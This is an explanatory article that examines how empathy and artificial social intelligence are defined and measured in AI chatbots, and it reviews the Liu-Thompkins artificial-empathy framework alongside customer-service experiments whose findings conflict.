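# Empathetic AI and artificial social intelligence: what the terms mean and whether machine social skill can be measured

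## What empathetic AI and artificial social intelligence mean

Empathetic AI is an AI system designed to detect a person's thoughts and feelings and to respond in a way that conveys understanding or care. Artificial social intelligence is a machine's broader ability to perceive social cues, infer what people believe and want, and act appropriately around them. Both terms can apply to robots, but much of the recent work concerns chatbots built on large language models ("models" for short), which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* cites recent surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults, and 13% of adolescents, had used AI for emotional support or mental health advice.

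Psychologists disagreed about how to define "empathy" and "social intelligence" long before anyone applied the terms to machines. Whether a chatbot counts as empathetic therefore depends a good deal on which definition a researcher uses.

### Felt, expressed and perceived empathy

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her mother died that afternoon, and that she missed the moment because she had stepped outside to take a work call. The chatbot replies that it is so sorry, that having been only a few minutes away must hurt terribly, and that answering the phone did not make her a bad daughter. It asks what her mother was like. The woman replies that nobody else has understood this all day.

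Felt empathy is the inner experience of sharing or caring about the woman's grief, and a reader cannot tell from the screen whether the chatbot has any. Expressed empathy is the empathetic behaviour in the reply: naming an emotion, mentioning the phone call, responding to self-blame she has only hinted at, and asking a question. A trained coder with a written rubric can identify these behaviours without knowing who wrote the reply or how the woman received it. Perceived empathy is how much empathy the woman, or an onlooker, says the reply shows.

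These do not always occur together. If the woman thinks she is texting a helpline volunteer and later learns that it was software, the expressed empathy is the same because the words are the same, but she may well think less of the reply. The review *AI-Generated Empathy*, by Desmond Ong and colleagues, reports that in recent studies people rate AI-written language as more empathic than human-written language, but rate a text lower when they believe an AI wrote it. A friend at her bedside, by contrast, may feel deeply for her but say something clumsy.

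The distinction comes from research on psychotherapy. *The empathy cycle* (Barrett-Lennard, 1981) divides an empathic encounter into phases. The listener resonates inwardly with what the other person is expressing, then tries to convey that understanding, and the other person takes it in or fails to. Barrett-Lennard expected "considerable slippage" between the phases, and *The Phases and Focus of Empathy* (Barrett-Lennard, 1993) explains where it arises. A therapist may resonate strongly but hold back because the client is anxious and talking fast, the session may end, or the client may hear something other than what the therapist meant.

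The evidence he cites supports him. Judges' ratings of how much empathy therapists conveyed usually correlated only weakly, and sometimes not at all, with clients' own reports of being understood. Therapists' reports about themselves matched their clients' reports little better. He did not think poor instruments could explain this, since the questionnaires gave consistent results. If measures of the phases correlate so weakly between two people, a chatbot's high score on one is weak evidence that it would score high on the others.

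Barrett-Lennard would also not have called the chatbot's reply expressed empathy unless something inward lay behind it. In his view, someone who merely observes another person's words and "technically mirrors back their substance, with manner of concern" has no empathy to express. Researchers who code chatbot replies against a rubric drop that condition and count the behaviour whatever its origin, so they could call a reply empathetic when he would not.

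Several recent projects avoid this dispute by starting from the user. *SENSE-7* (2025) defines empathy between people and AI by the user's experience rather than the machine's internal states. Its dataset contains 695 conversations between 109 office workers and general-purpose models, with the workers' assessments of single replies and whole conversations. The advantage of this approach is that researchers can ask users how they experienced a reply. The drawback is that empathy then depends partly on the user, so the same sentence can be empathetic to one person and grating to another.

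### The parts of human empathy

The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the English word "empathy" in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", and it has since gained other meanings. Most psychologists now divide empathy into parts, which the bereaved woman's message can illustrate.

Perspective-taking means working out what another person thinks, wants or feels. It is the main part of what psychologists call cognitive empathy. A friend takes the woman's perspective when they read the message and see that guilt is troubling her at least as much as grief. The friend can do this without feeling guilty or sad.

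Vicarious affect is the sharing of emotion, in which seeing someone's emotional state brings about a similar state in oneself. Its most primitive form is emotional contagion, in which a feeling spreads without the person necessarily keeping track of whose it was. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* gives the example of infants who cry when they hear other babies cry. Some scientists reserve "empathy" for sharing in which people distinguish their own feelings from the other person's. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* adopts a definition by Frédérique de Vignemont and Tania Singer with four conditions: the person has an emotional state; it resembles the other's; observing or imagining the other's experience brought it about; and the person knows that the other is its source. On this definition, a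 friend who understands someone perfectly and brings them dinner, but feels nothing, has not empathised with them.

Compassion is concern for another person's well-being together with a wish to relieve their suffering. Psychologists also call it sympathy or empathic concern. People can feel it without sharing the other person's feelings. Sharing those feelings does not guarantee compassion either, because someone overwhelmed by another's pain may just want to leave.

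Some parts of empathy carry over to machines better than others. Perspective-taking is almost unchanged as a task, since one can give a system the woman's message and ask what she is thinking. Emotional contagion is reduced to outward mirroring, such as a softer voice or sadder words. Empathic concern becomes recognizing distress and giving an impression of care. The marketing researchers Liu-Thompkins, Okazaki and Li adapt empathy to machines in a similar way. They use "artificial empathy" to mean human cognitive and affective empathy codified in computational models.

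Users seem to distinguish perceived empathy from felt empathy. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, interviewed 21 chatbot users in the United States about what empathy meant to them. Their answers fell into five components: understanding, resonating, caring, expressing and helping. Most participants thought resonating and caring were essential to empathy between people but absent from AI. Even so, understanding and help were enough to lead them to share more sensitive information than they otherwise would have. The researchers recruited only people who had already perceived empathy from a chatbot, so the interviews cannot show how common these views are. They do show that a person can sincerely call a chatbot empathetic while denying that it feels anything, so a high rating for perceived empathy is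 not evidence that the rater believes the chatbot feels empathy.

### One word for several things, several words for one

The psychologist Mark Davis told the Association for Psychological Science that for empathy, "everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees." Davis and his co-authors trace the confusion to two old mistakes. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. Emotional contagion, perspective-taking and compassion are all called "empathy", although different psychological mechanisms produce them. The jangle fallacy is assuming that one thing is two because it has two names. Davis and his co-authors propose keeping "empathy" only as an umbrella term, an "empathy universe", and making research claims in narrower terms: perspective-taking, vicarious affect, sympathy or compassion. When asked whether AI provides empathy, Davis responds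 by asking whether the messages indicate understanding or offer compassion.

Research on language models uses the term "affective empathy" for different things, an example of the jingle fallacy. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the ability to experience another person's emotions. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) defines it as the capacity to generate a response that fits the emotion one has perceived. A chatbot could meet the second definition just by giving a well-chosen reply, but there is no agreed way to check whether it meets the first. A reader could easily combine gains in "affective empathy" reported under the two definitions without realizing that they are gains in different things.

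*Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* puts its definition in a prompt that asks a model to improve an existing reply, 28 words long on average, along the affective dimension. The model can change the reply's wording but can't give it the ability to experience emotions. Any improvement is therefore in expressed empathy, although the dimension's name implies felt empathy.

Jangle, the use of different names for the same thing, is just as easy to find. Psychologists who study empathy write about cognitive empathy or perspective-taking, while others write about mentalizing or theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict behaviour. The definitions overlap almost entirely, but the terms belong to separate literatures with separate tests, and researchers who use one term often do not read findings published under another. The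 terms probably refer to a single ability, but this is not established because few studies have compared the tests directly.

Differences in how papers define empathy matter even when each paper states its own definition. In *The Practical Impacts of Theoretical Constructs on Empathy Modeling*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues adapted models to empathy tasks with one theoretical grounding and tested them on tasks with another. They found that the differences in definition significantly affected performance.

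Ordinary people also disagree about what empathy means, which complicates any study that asks them to score it. Cao and colleagues cite work by Hall and colleagues, replicated in 2025, in which people differed widely over which items from academic empathy scales matched their own idea of empathy. SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, suggested that clarity could often come from "sidestepping the term completely". This is sound advice for researchers writing a questionnaire, because a rating of how empathetic a reply was may reflect how well it showed understanding of what was troubling the rater or how caring it seemed. Asking about each separately gives answers that researchers can interpret.

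### Social intelligence, from Thorndike to machines

Most later work repeats the definition of social intelligence in Thorndike's *Intelligence and Its Uses* (1920), an article in *Harper's* magazine. Thorndike wrote that, for practical purposes, a person has three intelligences. Mechanical intelligence deals with things, and abstract intelligence deals with ideas and symbols. Social intelligence is the ability to understand and manage other people, and "to act wisely in human relations". He added that the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman for lack of social intelligence.

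Thorndike thought that a person who was good at one social occupation would commonly have done well in others. The other occupations he listed for a successful politician included salesman, hotel clerk and confidence man. A confidence man reads his victim accurately and says the right thing at the right time, but he has no compassion. Social intelligence and empathy both involve perspective-taking, but Thorndike's definition of social intelligence does not include kindness.

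He also doubted that anyone could test it. A tester could show a child photographs of faces and ask which lady is worried, or which one the child would ask for help, but he suspected that pictures could not replace real people. Social intelligence, he wrote, "eludes the formal standardized conditions of the testing laboratory". It requires human beings to respond to, time to adapt, and the use of face, voice and gesture.

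Most later psychologists kept only part of Thorndike's definition of social intelligence. Weis and Süß (2005), in *Social Intelligence*, point out that his wording has a cognitive half, understanding people, and a behavioural half, acting wisely among them. They found only one later definition, from 1933, that kept both. Others defined social intelligence as getting along with people, judging feelings and motives correctly, or knowing about the social world. The psychologist J. P. Guilford went furthest in dividing it up, with a 1967 scheme that included 30 separate social abilities, but the published tests based on it, which mostly used photographs and cartoons, measured understanding and not behaviour.

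*Human-Centered Artificial Social Intelligence (HC-ASI)* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the history of social intelligence to machines. Howard Gardner's "interpersonal intelligence" and Simon Baron-Cohen's work on theory of mind in the 1980s, and later the popular idea of emotional intelligence, gave engineers human abilities to imitate. Pan and colleagues note that some writers use "artificial social intelligence" for an ability of AI systems and others for a kind of AI system. They use it for the ability, which is more useful for measurement because a system can have an ability to a greater or lesser degree.

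Pan and colleagues find that existing definitions approach the ability from four angles. Interaction ability is exchanging verbal and non-verbal signals in line with social norms. Mentalizing ability is inferring beliefs and intentions that people have not stated. Affective ability is recognizing, understanding, expressing and managing emotion. Role positioning is understanding the purpose of the encounter and the system's own place in it. Pan and colleagues argue that a working system needs all four together. For example, a bank's chatbot that responds to a report of a stolen card like an old friend may have read the customer's distress correctly but misjudged its role.

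A compact definition from cognitive science covers social perception, theory of mind and social interaction. A broader one adds that the machine should establish social relations, adapt to others and show social responsibility. Judging a system against the broader definition would require watching it deal with the same people over weeks or months, since no single reply could satisfy it. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (2025) observes that AI researchers often narrow social intelligence to isolated elements, such as theory of mind or the recognition of social cues, without fitting them into a coherent whole. A system may therefore be called socially intelligent when it has shown only one of these abilities.

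Like empathy, social intelligence can be something that users perceive. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 200 adults in the United States, conducted in April 2026. The participants readily credited current AI agents with social intelligence, mainly because of what the agents visibly do rather than a belief that they have intentions of their own. All participants read a definition of social intelligence before answering, so their opinions were not entirely unprompted. Mathur and colleagues distinguish perceived social intelligence from performance on tests. A system may do well on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules used to compare AI systems, without users finding it socially intelligent, and users may credit a system with social skills that it lacks when tested.

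In *Artificial Social Intelligence*, Tennenholtz and Madmon use the term differently, to mean the study of populations of AI agents that trade, compete and negotiate with one another. For example, each lender in a market may use a loan-approval system that is fair by itself, but the market as a whole may still treat groups of borrowers unfairly. They describe this research as independent of the effort to compare machines with people, and it has no bearing on whether a chatbot understands a grieving user. The term's usual abbreviation, ASI, also stands for artificial superintelligence.

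Set side by side, the definitions differ most in their last two columns.

| Definition | Recognising cues | Inferring mental states | Fitting action | Lasting relationships | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, de Vignemont and Singer | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Empathy, Barrett-Lennard's full cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Social intelligence, Thorndike | Implied | Yes | Yes | No | No |
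| Artificial social intelligence, three-part definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Artificial social intelligence, broader definition | Yes | Implied | Yes | Yes | No |
| Artificial social intelligence, Pan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

Only the definitions of human empathy include feeling. An engineer could in principle build artificial social intelligence, in any of the senses listed, without taking a position on whether machines feel.

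### What a score can and cannot stand for

Researchers can test fitting action directly by writing a set of situations, deciding beforehand what would count as a fitting response, and comparing the machine's behaviour with it. Recognition is nearly as easy to test, since researchers can ask the system to name a person's emotion and check the answer against what that person says they felt. Inference is harder to test because a correct answer about what someone believes may come from working it out or from recalling a similar passage in the training text. To distinguish the two, researchers have to vary the story so that recall alone would produce a wrong answer.

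Behavioral tests cannot establish whether a system feels anything. A system trained on human letters of condolence would write "I am so sorry" whether or not anything in it corresponded to sorrow, so we can't tell from the sentence which is the case. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against confusing a response that reads as empathetic with a felt emotional state, which "may be present or absent". Whether empathy requires feeling is a philosophical dispute that no test score will resolve.

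Even when a definition covers only behaviour, a test based on it can be unreliable, meaning that it gives different results although the thing measured has not changed. A scoring rubric is unreliable if two coders count different empathetic behaviours in the same reply, or if one coder counts differently a week later. A model can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single run is only a sample of what it does.

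A test may instead lack construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability the test is named after. A standard example is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, one of the earliest broad tests of social intelligence. Its tasks included finding solutions to social problems, remembering names and faces, identifying the mental state behind a remark and choosing the best ending for a joke. Weis and Süß report that its scores correlated up to .70 with tests of verbal intelligence. At that level, verbal ability can account for about half of the variation in scores between people. The scores also did not agree with other indicators of social intelligence, as they should have if both measured the same thing. High reliability would not have solved this problem, because a test can measure vocabulary consistently without measuring social skill.

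Some tests based on observed behavior were better at distinguishing social skill from academic ability. One from 1983 did so by having raters judge how participants behaved in an interview. In another, from 1984, participants played a doctor questioning a patient, and their performance had few substantial correlations with academic intelligence, some of them negative. Results were less encouraging for a third set of measures, which used video scenes and had correlations with each other ranging from −.08 to .37. Weis and Süß suspect that written material in particular is a problem. Reading a description of a social scene is a different task from being in one, and it requires much the same abilities as a school exam.

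That suspicion applies more strongly to language models than to the people for whom psychologists designed the tests. These systems are trained on written language, and a written test of social skill can easily end up measuring verbal ability instead, the problem that discredited the George Washington test. Thorndike had already made the general point about abstract intelligence, which he considered the easiest kind to measure. Any limited series of tests, he wrote, gives only an approximate score, because it samples intelligence at work on limited problems. A person who has spent his life thinking in words will do better on a verbal test than an equally able person who has spent it thinking in chemical symbols. If someone has practised on the test or on similar ones, the score must be discounted before it can represent ability. A model may have read the test itself, along with many advice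 columns and counselling handbooks, and nobody has a formula for how much to discount its score.

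## The Liu-Thompkins framework and experiments with customers

Marketing researchers took an early interest in perceived empathy because companies were replacing service staff with software and customers did not always like the result. Liu-Thompkins, Okazaki and Li (2022), in *Artificial empathy in marketing interactions*, begin with two findings from 2019. Customers who knew that a sales agent was a bot were curter with it, bought less and thought it less empathetic than human salespeople. Humanoid service robots made customers more uncomfortable than human staff did. The paper proposes artificial empathy as a remedy and sets out what it consists of, how engineers could build it and when it would be worth having. It was published in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and much of the technology it describes is now outdated. But researchers still cite the framework, and most later experiments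 with customers bear on at least one of its claims.

### Human empathy turned inside out

Liu-Thompkins and colleagues define artificial empathy as human empathy written into computational models. Its three components are perspective-taking, empathic concern and emotional contagion. The names come from human empathy, but in a machine the last two largely consist of appearing to care about a customer's distress and appearing to share the customer's emotion.

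The paper describes human empathy using primatologist Frans de Waal's model, which arranges it in layers. Emotional contagion is at the core because it is automatic and unconscious. Empathic concern surrounds it. The outermost layer is perspective-taking, which is the most deliberate and tiring.

Liu-Thompkins and colleagues reverse the layers for machines, putting perspective-taking at the core and emotional contagion outermost, because perspective-taking is easier to build. Software can learn from accumulated data to guess what a customer wants, even though the same guess takes a person some thought. Engineers struggle to give a computer anything like the reflex by which people catch each other's moods.

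The order therefore ranks the components by how hard they are to engineer. It is not a sequence of steps, since an agent can mirror a customer's delight without knowing what caused it, and can recommend the right product without mirroring anything. The ranking is also out of date for text, because if contagion means only displaying an emotion, a language model can now do it from a short instruction, and a cheerful sentence is no harder to produce than a good recommendation. The ranking probably holds up better for faces and bodies. It would certainly hold for contagion in the full human sense, which the paper considers impossible for AI at its present stage.

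### How an agent would take a customer's perspective

The paper divides perspective-taking into three tasks of increasing difficulty. The easiest, preference construction, means inferring what customers like from what they have done or said. A navigation system does this when it learns a driver's habits. Gwyn, a chatbot for the American florist 1-800-Flowers, did it by asking five or six questions about the recipient before suggesting a gift.

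Personality assessment looks for traits that persist across settings, usually the "Big Five" of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Liu-Thompkins and colleagues cite a 2020 report that software inferred these traits from selfies better than human raters did. A shop might use the results to recommend brands whose image suits the customer's personality.

Goal inference is the attempt to work out why a customer is acting. Someone buying shoes to get fit and someone buying them for a new job may open the same page but need different advice. The paper proposes using inverse reinforcement learning for this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a reward, a number that measures how good each outcome is, and the system searches for the actions that earn the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes a person's actions,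 looks for a reward that would make those actions sensible, and then chooses its own actions to serve that reward.

In the Bayesian version, the system weighs each possible goal by how well it predicts what the person did:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a shop's system considers only two customer goals, fitness and office wear, and starts by treating them as equally likely. If 60% of fitness buyers open the page about cushioning, but only 10% of office buyers do, then one visit to that page raises the probability of the fitness goal from 50% to about 86% (0.6 divided by 0.7). Further clicks would raise or lower it.

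Real shoppers' goals are harder to infer because several goals can explain the same behaviour, and people make mistakes, so their actions do not always serve their goals. Liu-Thompkins and colleagues point to a 2020 method by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that accounts for mistakes by assuming that people plan imperfectly and sometimes fail. Such methods need more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning.

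### Concern and mirroring

To show empathic concern, an agent first has to detect an emotion. Marketing researchers have mostly looked for emotion in text, which software classifies as positive or negative. Speech adds pitch, speed and intensity, and cameras add facial expression and posture. Once the agent detects distress, it can respond in three ways. It can show that it is listening by asking questions that encourage the customer to explain and vent. It can acknowledge the distress with a sentence such as "I understand how frustrating this must be to you." Or it can adapt what it is doing, for example by changing the layout of a web page that seems to annoy the user.

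An agent that mirrored every emotion would answer anger with anger, so the paper proposes an appraisal routine that checks whether mirroring would help the conversation achieve its purpose. Mirroring an emotion tends to intensify it, so the agent should reflect happiness but not frustration, as well-trained staff do. It should also match how openly the customer shows emotion, since a customer who is pleased but reserved may not want an effusive reply. If mirroring passes the check, the agent expresses the emotion through words, emoticons, tone of voice, facial expression or posture. As of 2022, researchers had worked mainly on six basic emotions (joy, anger, surprise, sadness, fear and disgust), which Liu-Thompkins and colleagues thought too few for dealing with customers.

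### The pilot experiment

In its first three propositions, the paper predicts that higher artificial empathy will narrow the gap between how customers experience human and AI agents. Proposition 1 (P1) covers affective experience, meaning the customer's moods and emotions. An empathetic agent should amplify good moods and, when something has gone wrong, help the customer see the situation differently. P2 covers what the paper calls social activation, or how far the customer treats the exchange as a social encounter. Getting hotel details from a program may feel no more social than using a calculator, but empathetic behaviour should make the agent seem more present. P3 covers the quality of the social experience, which empathy should improve by building rapport.

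Liu-Thompkins and colleagues tested these three propositions in an online pilot study with 525 people in the United States. Their median age was 53, about 63% were women, and all had used a service chatbot before. Each participant read one of four versions of a dialogue in which a customer named Emma returns shoes that hurt her feet. The agent was either a human or a chatbot and showed either high or low empathy. Participants then rated the agent's empathy and Emma's experience.

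The paper's supplementary file contains the scripts. In the high-empathy version, the chatbot responds to Emma's complaint with "Ouch! I'm sorry that the shoes are uncomfortable for you." It finds her order without asking for the number, says "I see that you usually request package pickup for your returns", and suggests a softer pair. When she likes them, it adds "So happy you like them, Emma!" and a grinning emoji. The low-empathy chatbot responds to the same complaint with "What is your order number?"

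The average ratings were as follows.

| Emma's experience | Low empathy, human | Low empathy, AI | Gap | High empathy, human | High empathy, AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective quality | 6.14 | 5.65 | 0.49 | 6.10 | 5.96 | 0.14 |
| Social activation | 5.44 | 4.62 | 0.82 | 5.55 | 5.33 | 0.22 |
| Social quality | 5.68 | 4.60 | 1.08 | 5.74 | 5.59 | 0.15 |

The gap between the human agent and the chatbot changed most on social quality, shown in the last row. The human led by 1.08 points with a low-empathy script and by 0.15 with a high-empathy script. The gap shrank by 0.93 because the warmer script raised the chatbot's score by 0.99 and the human's by only 0.06. When the effect of empathy depends on who shows it, the result is called an interaction, and a joint test across the three outcomes found a significant one (p < .001). All three gaps were significant under low empathy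 and none was under high empathy. The paper concludes that the results support P1, P2 and P3.

### What the pilot measured

There is good evidence that the gap between the human and the chatbot shrank, but not that it closed. A non-significant difference means only that the data are compatible with no difference. From the published means and standard deviations, a rough 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap in social quality runs from −0.14 to 0.44, so the chatbot may have been slightly ahead, or the human may have kept about 40% of the original lead. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how large a gap they would treat as negligible, then show that the true gap was within that limit.

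The high-empathy agent also gives better service. It looks up the order, remembers how Emma likes to return things and offers the replacement shoes unprompted, whereas in the low-empathy version she has to ask whether the shop has anything softer. A reader might prefer the high-empathy agent because it saves Emma trouble. The framework would count the better service as perspective-taking, which is defensible, but it means the pilot cannot separate the value of kind words from the value of a well-kept customer record.

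The human and AI scripts also differ slightly, in ways that favour the hypothesis. The low-empathy human, who introduces himself as James, says "I can assist you with that. Could you please provide your order number?" The low-empathy chatbot skips the offer of help and the "please". In the high-empathy pair, the chatbot is warmer, saying "So happy you like them, Emma!" where the human says the more conventional "You are very welcome, Emma!" The human's extra courtesy would widen the gap between human and chatbot under low empathy, and the chatbot's extra warmth would narrow it under high empathy. These small differences probably do not account for a change of 0.93, but identical wording would have ruled them out.

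Participants separately rated how much empathy the agent had shown. In the low-empathy condition, they gave James 5.71 and the chatbot 4.70, although the two used almost the same words. Most of that gap must come from the label and the name, an instance of the AI penalty. In the high-empathy condition, James scored 6.08 and the chatbot 5.93. James's plain script thus scored nearly as high as the chatbot's warm one. People seem to assume that a human agent has some empathy, and much of the warm script's effect was to give the chatbot the credit James already had.

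The outcome measure, social quality, also comes close to measuring empathy a second time. Participants rated whether Emma had a sense of human contact, human warmth and human sensitivity, the three items listed in the web appendix, and these scores correlated .70 with ratings of empathic concern. Ratings of empathic concern and perspective-taking correlated .81, so participants hardly told the two components apart.

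No AI system took part in the pilot. The researchers wrote every line, including the ones in which the chatbot seems to notice Emma's discomfort and recall her habits. The pilot shows how people rate a written account of an empathetic chatbot dealing with somebody else. It doesn't test whether any machine in 2022 could have held that conversation. The web appendix describes a way to measure ability by having users rate their own emotions during a conversation and correlating these ratings with the emotions the agent detected. Liu-Thompkins and colleagues used only ratings of perceived empathy, and they call the design simplistic and the test preliminary.

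### When artificial empathy is useless or harmful

The rest of the paper is more cautious than its proposal. Artificial empathy creates value only if it improves the customer's experience and the better experience leads to something the customer or the company wants. Nine further propositions describe how either step can fail.

| Proposition | Where artificial empathy should help most | Where it should help less, or do harm |
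|---|---|---|
| P4, emotional signals | Customers skilled with emotions; live conversation by voice; moderately complex situations | Signals too few or too tangled to read |
| P5, need for affect | Customers who seek out emotional experiences | Customers who avoid them |
| P6, purpose | Activities people enjoy for their own sake | Errands with a goal |
| P7, competence | On an errand, an agent that gets the job done | An agent that fails at the job |
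| P8, acceptance | Customers willing to treat AI as a social partner | Customers who rank humans above all other beings |
| P9, authenticity | A skilful agent that seems to act for itself | A rigid chatbot with a menu of fixed replies |
| P10, human likeness | Moderately humanlike agents | Very mechanical agents, or almost human ones |
| P11, involvement | Purchases that matter to the customer | Routine reorders |
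| P12, brand | Brands that people think of as having human traits | Other brands |

P4 assumes that an agent can respond well only to emotions it can read. A routine request for information offers almost no emotional cues, while a high-stakes sale with a whole family in the room offers too many conflicting ones. An agent that misreads the mood leaves customers feeling more misunderstood than if it had ignored their feelings.

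P7 matters most for customer service, where people usually arrive with a problem. Liu-Thompkins and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Chen and colleagues examined service failures by humans and machines. Empathy reduced customers' anger when it came from a human employee but not when it came from a machine. On this view, an agent's sympathy helps little if the agent cannot fix the problem, for example by arranging a refund.

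The pilot tested none of these nine propositions. P4 and P10 would also be hard to refute, because they predict that the middle of a range is best without saying where the middle lies. If an empathetic robot failed, a researcher could always attribute the failure to its being slightly too human. P5, P8 and P11 would be easier to refute, because an experimenter can measure a customer's attitudes or vary the importance of a purchase and see whether the predicted reversal occurs.

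The paper also raises a privacy concern. A machine may permanently keep a recording of the tremor in a customer's voice, which a human agent would hear and then forget. Liu-Thompkins and colleagues left the effect of this on customers' trust to future research.

Liu-Thompkins does not appear to have published later work on the social capabilities of AI. Old Dominion University, where she teaches, lists her research interests as consumer loyalty and habit, loyalty programmes and internet marketing, and her later articles include one from 2024 on personalized email. Other researchers have done the experiments called for in the framework, and their results conflict.

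### Experiments in which empathy helped

Rohden and Espartel, in *Emotional artificial intelligence* (2026), report three experiments with 643 participants in total. In the first, 108 Portuguese consumers recruited through Facebook and Instagram imagined using a chatbot to track a parcel. The neutral chatbot said only "Type the number of your parcel." The empathetic one first said "I hope to help you find your package." Across the three experiments, people found the empathetic chatbots warmer and more competent, were more satisfied, and were more willing to recommend the service.

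The friendlier wording affected perceived competence even though it did not help find the parcel. Rohden and Espartel suggest that handling people well is itself a kind of competence. It may equally be a halo effect, in which a good impression on one point spreads to others. Hoping to help is ordinary politeness, so an experiment that contrasts it with a bare command provides little evidence about responses to distress.

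*No Hard Feelings*, by Efthymiou, Mari and colleagues, presented at a workshop in April 2026, reports a much more demanding test, in which people talked to a working system. The 394 participants telephoned a simulated bank about a missing $500 transfer. The voice assistant ran on Hume AI software that estimates emotion from the caller's voice. With half the participants, it responded to their emotions with supportive language and adjusted its tone, and with the other half it was polite but did not mention feelings. The researchers also instructed it to misunderstand half the callers in each group repeatedly before solving the problem.

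When the call went smoothly, the two versions performed about equally well. When it went badly, callers were more satisfied with the empathetic assistant (4.34 against 3.36) and reported less verbal aggression (3.79 against 4.22). Their language was also more positive, with an average sentiment score of 0.20 against −0.16. Anger in the callers' voices rose during failed conversations with the neutral assistant and stayed flat with the empathetic one.

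This is better evidence than any written scenario, because the participants were reacting to something that had just happened to them. However, the aggression score comes from a questionnaire after the call rather than a count of insults. The anger measurements come from the same Hume software that powered the assistant, and one of the four researchers works for Hume. Anger rose by 0.00077 per message, which would come to about 0.015 over twenty messages, and Efthymiou and colleagues do not explain how much audible anger that represents. The sentiment analysis used a separate word list, so it is a more independent check. Even this result concerns only the effect of empathetic behaviour, because the researchers did not report whether the assistant identified callers' emotions correctly.

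Bruder and Paul (2026), in *Service robot failure*, studied what happens when a restaurant robot makes a mistake, with and without an offer of monetary compensation. According to Rutsatz (2026), writing for the University of Augsburg, the five experiments indicate that a humanlike voice makes customers feel more supported when the restaurant offers no compensation. That would fit the framework's view that expression depends on tone as well as words, although a pleasant voice doesn't show that the robot understands a diner's complaint.

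### Experiments in which it backfired

*Bots with Feelings* (2022) proposed that positive emotion from an AI agent affects customers in two opposing ways. They may catch the good mood, or they may notice that a machine is expressing an emotion they did not expect it to have. According to Georgia Tech's summary of the paper's three studies, *Cheerful Chatbots Don’t Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022), people appreciated the emotion only if they expected it, which depended on the kind of relationship they wanted with the agent. For example, a customer who wants a quick transaction has little use for an enthusiastic chatbot.

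Some of the same researchers then studied empathy. Han, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service*, distinguished a chatbot's sympathy about a bad purchase from its sympathy about its own failure. They argued that sympathy about a purchase makes the chatbot seem warmer and improves ratings of the service, but that sympathy about its own failure makes it seem less competent and lowers ratings, perhaps because it draws attention to the mistake. They called their laboratory evidence for this "suggestive".

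Their later work is less encouraging for designers. The University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026) describes the team's three experiments, which included conversations with a live chatbot built on a language model. When the chatbots acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative emotions, they often provoked reactance, the irritation people feel when something threatens their control or oversteps a boundary. Customers disliked the idea that a machine could recognize their emotions. They judged the chatbot less competent and were less satisfied with the service. The university's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026) adds that empathy from human agents still worked.

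These results and those of Efthymiou and colleagues are hard to reconcile. Both teams tested live systems with unhappy customers. In the bank experiment, the assistant itself had caused the trouble. Han and colleagues had expected empathy to hurt in that situation, but it helped. One possible explanation is the difference between acknowledging frustration and mirroring it. Liu-Thompkins and colleagues had advised against mirroring negative emotions, and the South Florida chatbots did both, so the backfire could be consistent with the framework. Another possible explanation is that the bank's assistant always solved the problem in the end, as P7 requires. An experiment that varied acknowledgement, mirroring and success separately could distinguish between these explanations.

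A different kind of unfavourable result comes from comparing AI agents with human ones. *The Feeling Skills Gap* reports three experiments on service recovery, the effort to put things right after a failure. In the first, 130 Portuguese participants, nearly all of them women, read about a phone call to report deep scratches on a new household appliance. The agent, Mario, apologized, explained what had happened, sent a replacement within two hours and added a €15 gift card. Half the participants read that Mario was human and half that he was a voice-driven AI, but he followed the same steps in both versions.

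On seven-point scales, participants who read about the AI were less satisfied (5.87 against 6.39), expressed less loyalty (5.42 against 6.16) and thought the company cared less about its customers (5.09 against 5.68). The largest difference was in perceived empathy, where the AI scored 1.63 points lower. In a statistical analysis, perceived empathy could account for the other differences, but participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so a general dislike of AI service might have lowered every score. The second experiment, with 132 Americans, added an audio recording. In the third, the AI was at a disadvantage when the task called for emotional skill but not when it called for analysis.

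This experiment shows that a company gets less credit for the same apology when software delivers it. It cannot show that adding empathy to an AI does harm, because Mario's behaviour did not change. Satisfaction with the AI was still high, at 5.87 out of 7, probably helped by the free replacement within two hours.

Customers may still welcome empathy they know is simulated. *Why Consumers Prefer Chatbots' Simulated Empathy* (2026) used four experiments to test two opposing predictions about false empathy. People might tolerate it more from chatbots, because they don't expect chatbots to feel much, or more from humans, because they hold chatbots to a higher standard of honesty. The title suggests that the results supported the first prediction.

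Most of these studies measure what people say they feel or intend, so what customers go on to do is less clear. *Aligning (In)Congruent Chatbot–Employee Empathic Responses with Service-Recovery Contexts for Customer Retention* (Fan, Han and Wang, 2024) adds field data from hotel guests to a survey and experiments. It considers the chatbot and the hotel's employees together, including whether their empathy matched. This is closer to how companies use chatbots, because a guest with a serious complaint will often end up talking to a person.

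### Showing customers an agent's "emotions"

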